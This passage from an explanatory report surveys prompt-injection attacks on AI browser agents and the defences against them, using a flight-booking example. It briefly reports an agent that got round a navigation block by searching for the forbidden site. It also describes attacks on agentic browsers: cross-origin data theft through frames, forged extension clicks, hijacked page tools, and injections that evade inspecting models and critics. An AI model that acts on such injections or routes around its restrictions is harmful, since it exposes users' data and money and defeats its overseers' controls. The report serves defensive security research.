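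Another defence is adversarial training. The developer generates injections and trains the model on them to prefer the response that continues the user's task over the one that follows the attacker. However, the model may learn to recognise only the attacks it has seen. *LocalAlign* (2026) tries to make the training generalise by generating adversarial examples close to the target.

Injection classifiers are separate programs that look for attacks as the assistant works. A classifier that flags every instruction would block the airline's own form. *AlignSentinel* (2026) therefore sorts text into three classes: instructions that fit the user's task, instructions that conflict with it, and text that contains no instruction. It uses the language model's attention patterns to do this, and its accuracy exceeded 0.95 with every model tested. When it made errors, it mostly confused text that contained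 no instruction with instructions that fit the task, which should rarely matter for security.

Gao and colleagues also read attention patterns, but they look for the words that caused a particular tool call. Their system, AttnLocate, works in four steps:

1. It combines the attention weights behind the call, giving most weight to layers about two thirds of the way up the model.
2. A small neural network finds where the influential passage starts and ends.
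3. The system looks up who supplied that passage.
4. It flags the call as malicious if that supplier has less authority than the call requires.

AttnLocate caught 93.4% of unauthorised calls, with false alarms on 6.7% of legitimate ones. If those rates held in ordinary use, an assistant making 30 legitimate calls would trigger about two false alarms, and roughly one unauthorised call in 15 would still get through. The method also needs access to the model's weights and attention, which a developer renting a model over the internet usually doesn't have.

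Automated red-teaming finds attacks that developers can use to improve the other defences. A program writes an injection, checks what the assistant does, and tries again. Anthropic's internal attacker for its browser agent, for instance, tries and combines many techniques already known to work. An attacker that adapts is a much better test than a fixed list, because a model can score well on a list by having trained on similar examples. Anthropic also uses human attackers, and its system card for Claude Sonnet 5 describes a live bug bounty that pays outsiders for successful attacks.

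### Current success rates

Anthropic has published unusually detailed figures. VentureBeat noted that Anthropic's card for Claude Opus 4.8, unlike other companies' cards, separates results by surface, meaning the kind of environment the agent works in. The table gives results from Anthropic's 2026 models, with the number of attempts where known. The Gray Swan rows come from an injection benchmark run by that security firm.

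| Test | Model | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Graphical interface, 1 attempt | Opus 4.6 | 17.8% without safeguards |
| Graphical interface, up to 200 attempts | Opus 4.6 | 78.6% without safeguards, 57.1% with them |
| Coding, adaptive attacker, 1 attempt | Opus 4.8 | 7.03% without safeguards, 2.09% with them |
| Coding, adaptive attacker, 200 attempts per scenario | Fable 5 | 0.41% |
| Gray Swan, 15 attempts | Opus 4.8 | 5.5% |
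| Gray Swan, 15 attempts | Fable 5 | 2.8% |
| Gray Swan, 15 attempts | Opus 5 | 2.0% |
| Browser, 129 scenarios | Opus 5 | 0% |

Whether an attack succeeds depends as much on the environment the model works in as on the model itself. According to VentureBeat, the attack that worked so well on Opus 4.6 in a graphical interface failed in all 200 attempts in a restricted coding environment. A buyer who saw only the coding result would have badly underestimated the risk of letting that model use a browser.

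The 0.41% for Fable 5 is probably the chance that any one attempt succeeds, not the chance of at least one success in 200 attempts, because Digital Applied (2026) compares it with Opus 4.8's single-attempt rate of 2.09%.

The Decoder reports that no browser attacks on Opus 5 succeeded. Anthropic had professional red-teamers test Opus 4.8 in 129 web environments held out from training, and VentureBeat put the hijack rate at 31% before safeguards. The two results may not be directly comparable, because the Opus 5 result describes the model in Anthropic's own software, where safeguards outside the model may have helped. Finding no successful attacks in 129 scenarios is also consistent with a true attack success rate of up to about 2.3% in similar scenarios.

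Newer models have probably held or extended these gains. Opus 5.5, released in September 2026, matches or beats Opus 5 on Anthropic's injection tests, and according to Digital Matters it ties with Fable 5.1 for the lowest rate of any model on Gray Swan's benchmark. But Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 and its less restricted twin, Mythos 5.1, reports that Mythos 5.1 accepts unverifiable claims of authorisation somewhat more readily than Opus 5. Injected text often contains such claims. OpenAI describes GPT-6 Astra as significantly more robust to injection than GPT-5.6 Sol. All these results predate Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, and neither they nor the figures in the table show how those models or Google's Gemini 4 would perform.

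### Whether a low rate is low enough

One argument for optimism is that injection attacks' success rate is falling quickly. On Gray Swan's benchmark, the rate after 15 attempts fell by more than half between Opus 4.8 and Opus 5. Real attackers also face obstacles that red-teamers don't. Someone who posts a hostile review usually can't see how the assistant responds and revise the text, and the airline may delete the review or close the account. If most attempts fail and the rest do little damage, a company could treat injection like card fraud, as a cost to monitor and insure against.

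The opposing case starts with retries. If each attempt succeeds with probability p and attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in k attempts is 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* gives 2025 success rates of 4.7% for one strong attack, 33.6% for ten attempts and 63% for a hundred. With p = 4.7%, the formula predicts 38% for ten and 99% for a hundred. Retries helped the attacker a great deal, but less than they would have if attempts were independent, presumably because attacks succeeded quickly in some scenarios and kept failing in others.

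At Fable 5's rate of 0.41%, the formula gives a 56% chance of at least one success in 200 attempts. That is probably too high for an attacker who repeats similar attacks, but one who learns from each failure could do better. Attackers can also practise in private, because anyone can subscribe to the same assistant. They can test injections against it until one works, and only then post that one in a review on the airline's site, where it reaches every assistant that reads the page. If the injection worked on one visit in a thousand, 100,000 visits would produce about 100 compromised assistants.

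Benchmarks also measure the kinds of attack their makers thought of. In August 2026, SnipVote's *Breaking Claude Code Opus 5 Auto Mode* summarised a post by the software developer Simon Willison about an injection that made Anthropic's coding assistant run malicious code about 80% of the time. The assistant was using Opus 5, the model with the excellent browser score, in a mode meant to protect against such attacks. OpenAI conceded in December 2025 that prompt injection may never be fully solved.

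Some attacks need no persuasive text. Constantin (2026), in *AI agent security*, reports that another browser extension could forge a click to start one of nine built-in tasks in Claude for Chrome, including reading the user's Gmail, because Anthropic's extension did not check whether the click was real.

The sceptics have the better argument when a single successful attack can do serious harm. Falling attack success rates reduce the number of people harmed, and developers should choose a resistant model for that reason, but a payment needs a limit that holds even when the model has been fooled. A gate that enforces the $600 limit and pays only the airline would work equally well whether an attack fools the model 2% or 80% of the time. It would not stop a review from steering the assistant to a worse flight at $590, so the model's own resistance still matters for that kind of harm.

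## When one assistant reads and acts on many websites

Booking the Lisbon flight may require information from another site. Suppose the user adds that their passport number is in an old email. The mailbox and the airline have different origins, so the browser stops a script on either site from reading the other. The assistant can still carry the number across:

1. It opens the mailbox. The browser attaches the user's cookies, so the private messages load.
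2. A reading tool copies the email into the model's input, where the browser no longer controls what happens to it.
3. The assistant switches to the airline's tab, and the email stays in the conversation.
4. The model produces an action that types the number into the passenger form.
5. The browser carries out the typing as it would for a person at the keyboard. No script has tried to read another origin, so the same-origin policy has nothing to check.

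The user wanted this transfer, but the same steps could put the passport number in a public reply to a review if text in the review led the model to post it. Text on one site can also affect what an agent does on another, as when the note Hossen planted on one site caused agents to grant access on a different one.

Data can also leak without an attacker. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Same-Origin Policy for Agentic Browsers*, placed a page with private data in a frame on another site. They asked BrowserOS, an open-source browser with a built-in agent, to summarise the whole page and write the summary in a text box on that site. It copied the private data in every run. When the agent visited the two sites one after the other, with no hostile text on either, it leaked nothing. The frame matters because a user who asks for a summary of a page may not realise that part of it comes from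 another site.

### What seven browsers did in early 2026

Commercial products differ widely in how much of this they allow. Roesner and Kohlbrenner (2026), in *Agentic Browsers and the Same-Origin Policy*, tested seven in late January and early February 2026, including ChatGPT Atlas with and without its agent mode. They checked what each agent reads (such as frames, other tabs, hidden text and passwords), whether it fills in forms, obeys instructions on a page or runs JavaScript, and what it remembers between tabs.

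The outer test page said that Alice likes cats, and a framed page from another domain said that she likes horses. The researchers then asked the agent which animals Alice likes. If the answer included horses, the agent had read the frame. The researchers counted a single success as enough, and repeated each failed attempt at least three times in a new chat.

| Product | Reads frames from other origins | Reads tabs from other origins | Types text when the user asks | Types text when the page asks |
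|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brave Leo | No | With permission | No | No |
| ChatGPT Atlas | No | Through chat memory | With permission | With permission |
| ChatGPT Atlas, agent mode | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| Chrome with Gemini | Yes | With permission | Yes | No |
| Claude for Chrome | Yes | With permission | Yes | No |
| Edge with Copilot | No | Yes | No | No |
| Firefox AI mode | No | No | No | No |
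| Perplexity Comet | Yes | No | Yes, except passwords | No |

Atlas in agent mode had every capability the attack required, and the researchers used it to demonstrate the theft of data from another site. Their page embedded a page from that site in a frame and contained instructions to include the frame's contents in any summary and enter the summary in a form. When the user asked for a summary, Atlas followed the instructions, and the form automatically sent the summary to the attacker's server.

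The attack also worked in reverse, with the framed page stealing data from the page around it. This direction is probably more dangerous, because many sites carry framed advertisements, while sites with private data generally block other sites from loading it in a frame. On the airline's page, an advertisement could steal the passenger details the user had just typed.

Chrome with Gemini, Claude for Chrome and Comet could also read the frame and type into the page, but they did not follow the researchers' simple injection. The researchers did not try to write a better one. Claude for Chrome could do the most damage if an injection succeeded, because it could run JavaScript inside another site's frame.

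The researchers gave every vendor more than 60 days' notice. Brave, Google and Microsoft sent thoughtful replies. OpenAI declined the report because it did not include an end-to-end prompt injection attack. Anthropic, Mozilla and Perplexity had not replied when the paper came out.

A manual test like this shows what an agent did, but often not why. Firefox displays the prompt it sends to the model, and that prompt leaves out frames, so no injection could make the model reveal them. The reason is less clear for Atlas without agent mode, which sometimes included framed text in early trials but never in the final ones. This suggests that the model may have been refusing to use text it could read, and a cleverer injection might overcome that refusal. The table lists "No" for both products, so a threat model should treat a "No" as a boundary only if the vendor documents that code enforces it.

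These products have changed since February, and later tests cover only some of them. Wang and colleagues, whose paper appeared in June, had agents handle private data on one site and then visit another where an attacker had placed hostile text. They counted a leak only if the agent wrote exactly the data the attacker wanted. Adding up their results gives 99 leaks in 150 runs for Atlas with GPT-5.5, 92 in 150 for Comet with Claude Sonnet 4.6, and 100 in 150 for Comet with Gemini 3.1 Pro. Attackers did best when they owned the whole page. Atlas leaked in 29 of 30 runs on imitation Google Forms, compared with 70 of 120 on the other sites.

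Each pairing of sites had only three runs, on synthetic pages, so the rates are rough. Still, the runs show that data could cross between sites in both products months after the Washington study. Wang and colleagues did not repeat the frame test on Atlas or Comet, so either vendor may have blocked frames since. Newer models that resist injection better would leak less often, but data could still cross between sites.

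### Four ways to keep sites apart

A rule for keeping sites apart must cover every way of reaching a site. In *ceLLMate*, Meng, Feng and colleagues (2025) describe an agent that, when blocked from navigating directly to Hacker News, searched for the site on DuckDuckGo and clicked the result.

Trail of Bits propose an extended same-origin rule, in which the browser keeps a list of every origin whose content has entered the chat. If the list is empty, the assistant may send requests anywhere. If it has one origin, the assistant may send requests only to that origin. If it has several, the assistant may not send any requests, because nobody can tell which origin influenced the model's output.

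In the flight example, the list is empty when the user types the request. Opening the airline's page adds the airline to the list, and the assistant can then search, choose a seat and pay, as long as all of this happens on the same origin. If a review contains an instruction to open the mailbox, the browser blocks the attempt.

But the rule also blocks the passport task. Once the assistant has read the email and the airline's page, it can't submit anything. An attached PDF itinerary would have the same effect, because each file counts as a separate origin. The framed advertisement could too, unless the browser hides it from the model. Web search is allowed only while the list is empty. Search results mix text from many sites, so a strict version of the rule would stop the assistant from opening any of them in the same chat.

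Google's design for Chrome, **Agent Origin Sets**, is more permissive. *Architecting Security for Agentic Capabilities in Chrome* (Parker, 2025) describes a gating function that decides which origins are relevant to the task and sorts them into two sets. The agent can only read the origins in one set, but can read and act on those in the other. The model never receives frames from unlisted origins. The gating function doesn't read web content, so a hostile page can't inject instructions into it directly.

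For the passport task, the mailbox would be read-only and the airline's site would be writable. The assistant could then copy the passport number from the email to the booking form, but a review could not make it send an email. The assistant would not see the advertisement. The design would also let it compare fares on several sites and book on one.

The gating function would block useful detours that it classified as irrelevant, such as checking a hotel's cancellation terms before choosing a flight. Chrome also lets the model write only known, public addresses, so that it can't hide private data in a link. This would probably stop the model from writing a link to the user's own booking page.

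The weak point is the model's judgement of whether a new origin is relevant during navigation. Roesner and Kohlbrenner say it is unclear how well this judgement withstands malicious input. Once the assistant can write to the airline's site, the origin sets don't stop it from booking three seats to Porto instead of one to Lisbon. The first version tracked only the writable set, which may explain why Gemini was still reading frames from other origins in the Washington tests seven weeks after Google's announcement.

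**A separate profile without the user's cookies**, the isolation that Trail of Bits recommend, keeps the user's logins out of the assistant's browser. Atlas's agent mode offers a choice between using the user's cookies and loading generic pages.

In this profile, the assistant can find a $500 fare but can't pay with the saved card, use the passenger's air miles or read the old email. Signing in to the airline there restores access to the booking. Checking in, changing a seat and finding a receipt all need a login too, so the profile suits research better than errands. If the user types the passport number into the chat, a hostile page may still get the assistant to send it out, because the profile doesn't protect the conversation.

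**Policies supplied by websites.** Meng and colleagues' system, ceLLMate, controls individual actions as well as sites. It checks HTTP requests, the messages a browser sends to a website's server, because a request to place an order has a clear meaning, unlike a click at certain coordinates. Each website publishes an "agent sitemap" that matches its requests to named actions such as viewing a cart or placing an order. The website or another trusted party also writes policies that allow an action, forbid it or set conditions on it.

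With ceLLMate, an airline might publish an action called PlaceBooking and a policy that permits it up to a maximum price. Before the assistant reads any page, a language model selects the policies that fit the user's task and sets the maximum to $600. The user confirms the selection, and a browser extension then checks every request against it. A price limit alone would permit two bookings at $590 each, so ceLLMate can also count matching requests and allow only one.

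In tests on 36 travel tasks, three models chose exactly the right policies for 34 to 36 of them. They were less reliable on 32 shopping tasks that also required a value such as a spending limit, getting everything right in 26 to 31. The user's confirmation therefore matters, because without it the code would enforce any wrong limit a model chose.

To test ceLLMate's blocking, the researchers wrote 12 scripts that behaved like a completely hijacked agent on the code-hosting site GitLab, for example by deleting projects. ceLLMate blocked all 12, but the active policy clearly ruled out every action. The researchers acknowledge that the system can't prevent misuse of a permitted action, such as booking a worse flight within the price limit.

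ceLLMate refuses requests that don't name a site, such as "find me the cheapest flight to Lisbon". It also depends on websites to write complete sitemaps and keep them up to date. An airline has good reason to protect its customers' accounts, but less reason to help them cap their spending.

The table applies each approach to four versions of the flight request.

| Request | Extended same-origin rule | Agent Origin Sets | Profile without cookies | ceLLMate |
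|---|---|---|---|---|
| Book on a named airline with the saved card | Yes, if everything is on one origin | Yes | Only after signing in to the airline | Yes, if the airline supplies a sitemap |
| Compare three named airlines and book the cheapest | No | Yes, if the gate admits all three | Can compare, but must sign in to book | Yes, if all three supply sitemaps |
| Take the passport number from an email and book | No | Yes, if the gate admits the mailbox | Only after signing in to both sites | Yes, if both sites supply sitemaps |
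| Find the cheapest flight on any site | No | Yes, if the gate admits each site | Can search, but must sign in to book | No |

The separate profile is the easiest of these to set up today, and it doesn't need the airline's cooperation. A product that must handle all four requests needs something closer to Google's design, with a separate check on the purchase.

### Why origins are the wrong unit

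Zverev, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *SPIDES*, argue that restoring the same-origin policy is neither necessary nor sufficient. They built 28 linked test websites with 56 ordinary tasks, 22 of which required moving data between origins and would fail under a rule that blocks every such transfer. The rule would also have no effect on 26 of their 56 attacks, which took place within a single origin.

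Zverev and colleagues tested SOPGuard, a defence that Wang and colleagues had built to ask the user for approval when text from one origin is about to enter a page on another. SOPGuard reduced the leak rate to zero in Wang and colleagues' own tests, but in those by Zverev and colleagues, between 53.2% and 73.2% of attacks succeeded against it, depending on the model.

The results are compatible because Wang and colleagues tested only leaks between origins, while the later benchmark also included leaks within a site and unauthorised actions such as purchases. Zverev and colleagues assumed a very strong adversary, who in most of the attacks dictated the model's next action as soon as hostile text reached it. Their percentages depend on this assumption and on their choice of attacks, so they can't be used to predict how often SOPGuard would fail in ordinary use. But the results show that a defence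 can enforce the origin boundary perfectly and still let a review on the airline's site trigger a purchase there. To stop that attack, a defence has to track who wrote each value as well as which site served it.

Scripts make the problem worse. An advertisement in a frame has its own origin, but an advertising or analytics script that the airline loads directly into its page runs with the airline's origin. This would matter more for assistants under WebMCP, a draft web standard that lets a page offer tools for an assistant to call. The airline could offer a flight search or a checkout as a tool, so the assistant would not have to click through forms, but every script on the page can add tools to the same list.

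*WebMCP-Phalanx* (Lee, Chang and colleagues, 2026) showed that a compromised third-party script could use that access to remove the site's tools or replace them with its own. These attacks succeeded in all 20 trials. On the airline's page, the assistant might mistake a replacement tool for the airline's checkout and send the passenger's details to an attacker who had compromised an analytics company's script.

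The defence gives each script an unforgeable credential when it registers a tool, and the script must present that credential to change or remove the tool. With this defence in place, removal and replacement attacks failed every time. However, the hostile script can still register a new tool and receive a valid credential for it, so having a credential doesn't show that the airline trusts the script.

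Labels based on these credentials therefore did not reduce the success of attacks that put hostile text in a tool's description. These attacks succeeded in 71 of 80 trials with the labels and 69 of 80 without any defence. The researchers then added a second model, which couldn't call tools, to inspect descriptions before the main model read them. This stopped all 80 attacks. But when an attacker knew the inspecting model's prompt and could revise the attack after each failure, 15 of 16 attacks succeeded, because the attacker moved the persuasive text from the description into the tool's name.

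Lee and colleagues conclude that the standard needs to change. Browsers would have to record which script registered each tool, and sites would have to declare which scripts they trust. They tested their defence with a JavaScript imitation of the browser features it needs, so browser makers would still have to build those features. Until then, an airline that offers a checkout tool can reduce the risk by keeping third-party scripts off the page that contains the tool.

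### Other browser extensions

Browser extensions are a separate gap because they run under different permissions from page scripts. Lee and colleagues exclude them from their threat model, and Meng and colleagues assume that no malicious extension interferes with theirs. The forged click that let another extension start built-in tasks in Claude for Chrome shows why that assumption matters.

Agent Origin Sets and ceLLMate both start from the user's request. If an extension can forge a request to read the user's Gmail, a gating function could correctly conclude that Gmail is relevant and admit the site. The extended same-origin rule would allow the read too, because the chat would contain no other origin. ceLLMate would at least show the user a confirmation they weren't expecting, provided the extension couldn't also forge a click on it.

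The assistant's own extension must therefore verify that a request came from the user. Companies can also use Chrome's enterprise policies to control which extensions employees install. Home users can get much the same protection by running the assistant in a browser profile with no other extensions.

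## Tracking where data came from before it reaches an action

When an assistant pays for a flight with the user's card, code can stop a review from determining which flight it buys only if there is still a record of where the flight number came from. Information-flow control keeps that record by attaching a label to every value and combining the labels whenever a program combines the values. It refuses an action if any argument carries a label that the action's policy forbids. Dorothy Denning described the idea for ordinary programs in 1976, and since 2025 several research groups have applied it to AI assistants.

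### How labels combine

In *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025) describe labels with two parts. One part lists everyone who could have written a value, and the other lists everyone who may read it. When a program builds a value z from x and y, the label of z follows from theirs:

writers(z) = writers(x) ∪ writers(y)

readers(z) = readers(x) ∩ readers(y)

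The list of possible writers can only grow, and the list of permitted readers can only shrink.

Two policies then cover most attacks. A consequential action, such as a payment, may go ahead only if no untrusted person could have written any of its inputs. An action that sends data out may go ahead only if everyone who can see the destination is allowed to read the data.

The trace below applies both policies to the flight task. The passport number is in an email the user sent to themselves. The payment policy trusts the user and the airline.

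| Step | Possible writers | Permitted readers | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read the $500 fare for flight A | Airline | Anyone | Stored with its label |
| Read a review recommending flight B | Any customer | Anyone | Stored with its label |
| Read the passport number | User | User, airline | Stored with its label |
| Pay for flight A | User, airline | Anyone | Allowed |
| Pay for flight B because the review named it | User, airline, any customer | Anyone | Refused, because a customer may have chosen the flight |
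| Post the passport number under the review | User | User, airline | Refused, because anyone can read the post |

The code never has to judge whether the review looks malicious.

The trace works because the values stay separate, but a language model mixes them. Nobody can tell for certain which parts of the input influenced the output, so Costa and colleagues give everything the model writes the combined label of everything in its input. After the assistant reads one customer review, every payment it proposes is labelled as partly written by a customer, and the policy blocks even the correct payment. To remain useful, the assistant has to keep untrusted text away from the model that chooses its actions.

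### The dual-model pattern and CaMeL

In 2023, Simon Willison proposed a way to track where data came from, now known as the dual-model or dual-LLM pattern. One model, the planner, reads only trusted text and can call tools. A second model, the reader, handles untrusted text and has no tools. The planner refers to untrusted values by variable names, without receiving their contents.

The pattern protects the plan but not the data. If the user asks the assistant to send a file to an address in some meeting notes, a hostile edit to the notes can change the address while every step still follows the plan. CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues published in 2025 in *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design*, adds labels to deal with this. Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues (2026), in *CaMeLoT*, describe how it works. For the flight, the steps would be:

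1. The planner reads the user's request and the tool descriptions, and writes a short program in a restricted form of Python. The program might fetch the Lisbon fares, choose the cheapest, compare it with $600 and pay.
2. An interpreter, which is ordinary code, runs the program. It stores each tool's result in a variable, labelled with its sources and permitted readers.
3. Where the program needs something from free text, such as a baggage allowance, the interpreter passes the text to the reader. It stores the answer with the label of the text.
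4. Before each tool call, the interpreter runs a policy function on the tool's name, its arguments and their labels. The function allows or denies the call.

Hostile text in the third step can make the answer wrong, but it can't add a step to the program.

Nikolaou and colleagues describe a program that reads a chat channel, has the reader extract Bob's email address, and tries to send a message to it. Anyone in the channel could have supplied the address, so a rule that recipients must come from a trusted source blocks the message. The rule would block it even if the address really were Bob's, and such refusals are one reason labelled systems complete fewer tasks.

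How much CaMeL lowers task completion depends heavily on the planner. Nikolaou and colleagues ran it with Claude Haiku 4.5 on AgentDojo, a benchmark with 97 simulated office, travel, banking and messaging tasks, and it completed 49 of them with no attacker present. Many of the failures came from poor plans, not refusals. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) tested five models of widely varying ability on a different set of professional tasks. CaMeL lowered the completion rate by 21.6 percentage points on average, but by only 13.4 for the two strongest models, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.5.

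The same researchers found that labels can get lost when one agent hands work to another. In their test, a coordinating agent asked a database agent for information about job applicants, then put a summary into its instructions to a messaging agent. CaMeL protected all three agents, but the messaging agent's planner treated the whole message, including an injection from the database, as its user's request and emailed the applicants' details to an outsider.

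Their fix sends instructions and data through separate channels, and the interpreter rejects any instruction that depends on a tool's output. On a multi-agent version of AgentDojo, attacks succeeded in 12.9% of runs without CaMeL, 0.2% with CaMeL on each agent, and none with the fix. GPT-5.5 resisted every attack without CaMeL or the fix, so these attacks can't show how much CaMeL helps a strong model.

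### FIDES

Costa and colleagues at Microsoft built FIDES, a system that chooses one action at a time instead of writing the whole program first. When a tool returns a result, ordinary code compares the result's labels with the label of the planner's input and hides only the parts that would make the planner's label more restrictive. On the airline's page, the planner could see the fares but would see only variable names in place of the reviews.

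The planner can also query the reader and restrict the form of the answer. Suppose the user wants a calendar event if any of their last three emails contains a meeting request. The reader returns a yes or no, which the planner can see. If the answer is yes, the reader extracts the date and participants into a variable, which the planner passes to the calendar tool without seeing its contents. A hostile email can cause a false yes, but a single yes or no can't carry an instruction to do something else. The label also records the type of answer, so a policy can accept a yes or no where it would reject free text.

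In the 2025 tests on AgentDojo, 152 attacks succeeded against an ordinary agent running GPT-4o. Hiding untrusted text reduced this to 21. Those attacks still succeeded because the planner could reveal the text and carry on. With policy checks, no attack succeeded. The table shows the percentage of tasks each version completed with no attacker present.

| Agent | Office | Travel | Banking | Messaging |
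|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, no policy checks | 75.0 | 70.0 | 98.8 | 93.3 |
| Ordinary, with policy checks | 37.0 | 73.0 | 37.5 | 20.0 |
| FIDES, with policy checks | 59.0 | 41.0 | 52.5 | 47.6 |

Selectively hiding text restored much of the performance lost to the checks, except in travel, where the policies already allowed many tools to run on untrusted data and GPT-4o had trouble using the variables. OpenAI's o1, an early reasoning model, raised the travel figure for FIDES to 68%. Both models are now well out of date. But some failures would remain with any model, because many of the banking tasks require the agent to read a file and follow the instructions in it, which is what the policy is meant to prevent.

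FIDES also doesn't stop leaks through the assistant's choice of action. If an assistant opens the airline's medical refund page only when an email mentions an illness, anyone who can see which pages it opens can infer the illness, even though the assistant hasn't copied any text from the email.

### Why browsing is harder

Costa and colleagues call a task data-independent if the same sequence of tool calls solves it whatever the data is. Browsing tasks often aren't data-independent, because the next button may appear only after the previous click, and a cookie banner or a sold-out notice changes what the assistant must do. Browser tools also lack a fixed effect. A policy can treat "send email" as consequential, but a click might open a menu or delete an account. Web pages also rarely have labels showing who wrote each part.

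One response is to plan for everything that might appear. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (Foerster, Blanchard et al., 2026) adapts CaMeL to agents that operate a desktop. The planner writes a program with many branches before any model sees the screen, and a separate vision model answers questions such as whether a cookie banner is visible. The average plan had 41 tool calls and 213 lines of code, compared with 5 calls and 52 lines for AgentDojo, and about half of each plan was fallbacks that didn't run.

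Of 109 tasks that Claude Sonnet 4.5 had completed when it could see the screen, the version with a planner that could not see the screen completed 28.4% in one attempt. The headline figure of 57% counts a task as complete if any of five attempts succeeded. That figure is of little use for tasks such as booking a flight, where the assistant may already have paid by the time an attempt fails.

*Securing Web Agents with the Compile-Then-Execute Paradigm* (Chow, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) describes another approach, which avoids the screen by giving the planner a documented set of functions for each website, such as searching for a product or adding it to a cart. The agent, Baya, writes and tests a program before it contacts the live site. If the program fails on the live site, the planner receives only error messages that contain no website content.

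Baya completed 77.8% of 581 web tasks. An ordinary agent with the same functions completed 66.7%, and one with only a browser completed 55.1%. On a separate injection benchmark, no attacks succeeded against Baya, while 16.2% and 25.5% succeeded against the two ordinary agents. Baya took 327 seconds per task, compared with 87 for the ordinary agent with the same functions.

Separating the plan from the data therefore doesn't always reduce the number of completed tasks. But the researchers built the functions by hand for four sites, and someone would have to do the same for the airline. The benchmark also favours the design. An earlier analysis of the benchmark's original version found no tasks whose steps had to come from untrusted content, such as "find the email from my boss and do whatever it says". Chow and colleagues accept that Baya can't do such tasks securely.

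A less drastic option is to let the planner see the page with the untrusted parts hidden. Nikolić, Zverev and colleagues (2026), in *Untrusted Content Masking for Web Agents with Security Guarantees*, replace reviews, comments and advertisements with placeholders. The planner can ask a reader about a placeholder, but the answer must be a number, a date, a yes or no, or a choice from a list. On ten test sites, agents completed about as many tasks as before, at 1.05 to 1.84 times the cost. On GitLab, some tasks failed because they needed free text, such as a description of a requested feature. These tasks succeeded when the user could approve the text before the planner saw it.

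SPIDES, Zverev and colleagues' successor to FIDES, adds full labels to this approach. Site operators mark each page element with its trustworthiness and permitted readers. If untrusted text has influenced the planner, the system asks the user before any click, navigation or form submission on a site where the user may have an account. In the worst-case tests where most attacks had beaten SOPGuard, none succeeded against SPIDES. Across five models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5, SPIDES completed 67.1% to 86.1% of ordinary tasks and needed an average of 1.84 approvals per completed task. These results assume a user who never approves a harmful request.

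These systems also assume that labels are correct. On a trusted site, SPIDES treats any element without a label as trusted, so an airline that forgot to mark its reviews would lose the protection without warning. Nikolić and colleagues labelled three real sites by hand and needed only 15 to 30 marking rules for each. They also had a language model infer the rules from the page's structure, with the text removed so that it couldn't mislead the model. They report that the model missed none of the untrusted kinds of element on Reddit, but about 7% on Booking.com and 10% on GitLab. Those miss rates are impressively low for automatic labelling but too high to guarantee protection, since an attacker needs only one unmarked place to write.

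### What hostile data can do to a fixed plan

With the plan fixed, a reviewer can no longer make the assistant open the mailbox or pay a stranger. They can still supply false data to a step that the plan already contains. Suppose the user had asked for the best-reviewed Lisbon flight under $600. Nikolić and colleagues' analysis suggests several ways to interfere:

- **Skewing a total.** Fake reviews raise a flight's average score. If the reader handles each review in a separate call, a hostile review can corrupt only its own score, so the attacker needs many of them.
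- **Corrupting one answer.** Text in a review makes the reader report that a flight includes baggage when it doesn't.
- **Hijacking a selection.** The attacker writes one option so that the reader mistakes it for the one the user meant. The assistant then performs the right action on the wrong item. Asking about all the options, and raising an alarm if several match, would catch some of these attacks.

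Attackers can also exploit a plan's fallback branches, an attack Foerster and colleagues call branch steering. Their plans routinely included a check for a cookie banner to dismiss. When the researchers drew a fake banner inside an advertisement, the vision model returned its position and the click led to an attacker's website, even though every step was in the plan. *Web Agents Should Adopt the Compile-and-Execute Paradigm* (2026) makes the more general point that fixing a click instruction in advance doesn't determine what the click will do.

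Foerster and colleagues tried two defences. The first compared the screenshot with the page's element tree. This exposed the fake cookie banner in simple image advertisements, where the tree contained the word "Advertisement", but failed with advertisements built from HTML. The second used other models as checkers. They had difficulty distinguishing fake cookie banners from real ones without also blocking legitimate steps, and small changes to an advertisement's pixels let it through even at a very cautious setting.

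Labels help here if they stay attached to the reader's answers. The masking system passes short answers to the planner without a label, and 4.6% to 6.8% of attacks got through this way in Zverev and colleagues' worst-case tests. SPIDES keeps the label, so a false answer leads to an approval request instead of an unnoticed purchase. The user must then notice that the assistant has chosen the wrong flight, which may be hard if the false answer is the only information they have.

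### Google's User Alignment Critic

Chrome's built-in agent reverses CaMeL's order. Its planning model reads the page, and a second Gemini model, the User Alignment Critic, then checks each action the planning model proposes. Parker explains that the critic receives only metadata about the action, not unfiltered web content, and decides whether the action serves the user's stated goal. If not, it vetoes the action and gives the planning model feedback so it can try again. After repeated vetoes, the planning model can return control to the user.

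This design avoids much of the difficulty with browsing. The planning model can respond to a sold-out notice or an unfamiliar form, and websites don't have to supply labels or functions. If a review led the agent to open the user's mailbox during a flight booking, the critic would have a good chance of detecting that email was unrelated to the task.

But the critic gives a weaker guarantee than a rule in code. A rule that the amount must not exceed $600 and the payee must be the airline always gives the same result for the same values, and a developer can test it at the limit. A model's judgement has an error rate that nobody can measure for every possible action. The critic's isolation is also incomplete, because the planning model chooses the action the critic sees and has read the web content that Parker says can't poison the critic directly. A task-aligned injection, such as the false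 fee for holding the fare, could lead the planning model to propose an action that sounds like part of booking a flight. The model-based checkers that Foerster and colleagues defeated had looked at the hostile screen, so their failure doesn't show that Chrome's critic would fail as often.

AttnLocate, a detector by Gao and colleagues, only estimates which text led to a tool call, whereas an interpreter like CaMeL's records the source as it handles each value.

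A rule, on the other hand, covers only what someone thought to write down, so a critic is most useful for the many small choices that rules miss. For example, it might reject travel insurance that the user never asked for, even if the total stayed under $600. Chrome uses both kinds of check. One of its rules is a fixed list of sensitive sites, such as banks, and Chrome asks the user before the agent opens one.

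### Correct labels on old data

None of these labels shows when the assistant read a value. CaMeL's labels record a value's sources and who may read it, and FIDES's labels also record the type of answer. If the fare rises from $500 to $700 after the assistant reads it, the stored value is still correctly labelled as written by the airline and readable by anyone. The payment policy accepts it, and so does a rule that compares the stored $500 with the $600 limit.

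CaMeLoT, Nikolaou and colleagues' extension of CaMeL, comes closest to dealing with time. Before any tool runs, it checks the whole plan against rules about the order of steps, such as getting approval before disconnecting a computer from the network. A similar rule could require the program to reread the fare immediately before paying. But these rules don't measure the time between steps, and the price can still change after the program rereads it and before it pays.

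## Pages that change between reading and acting

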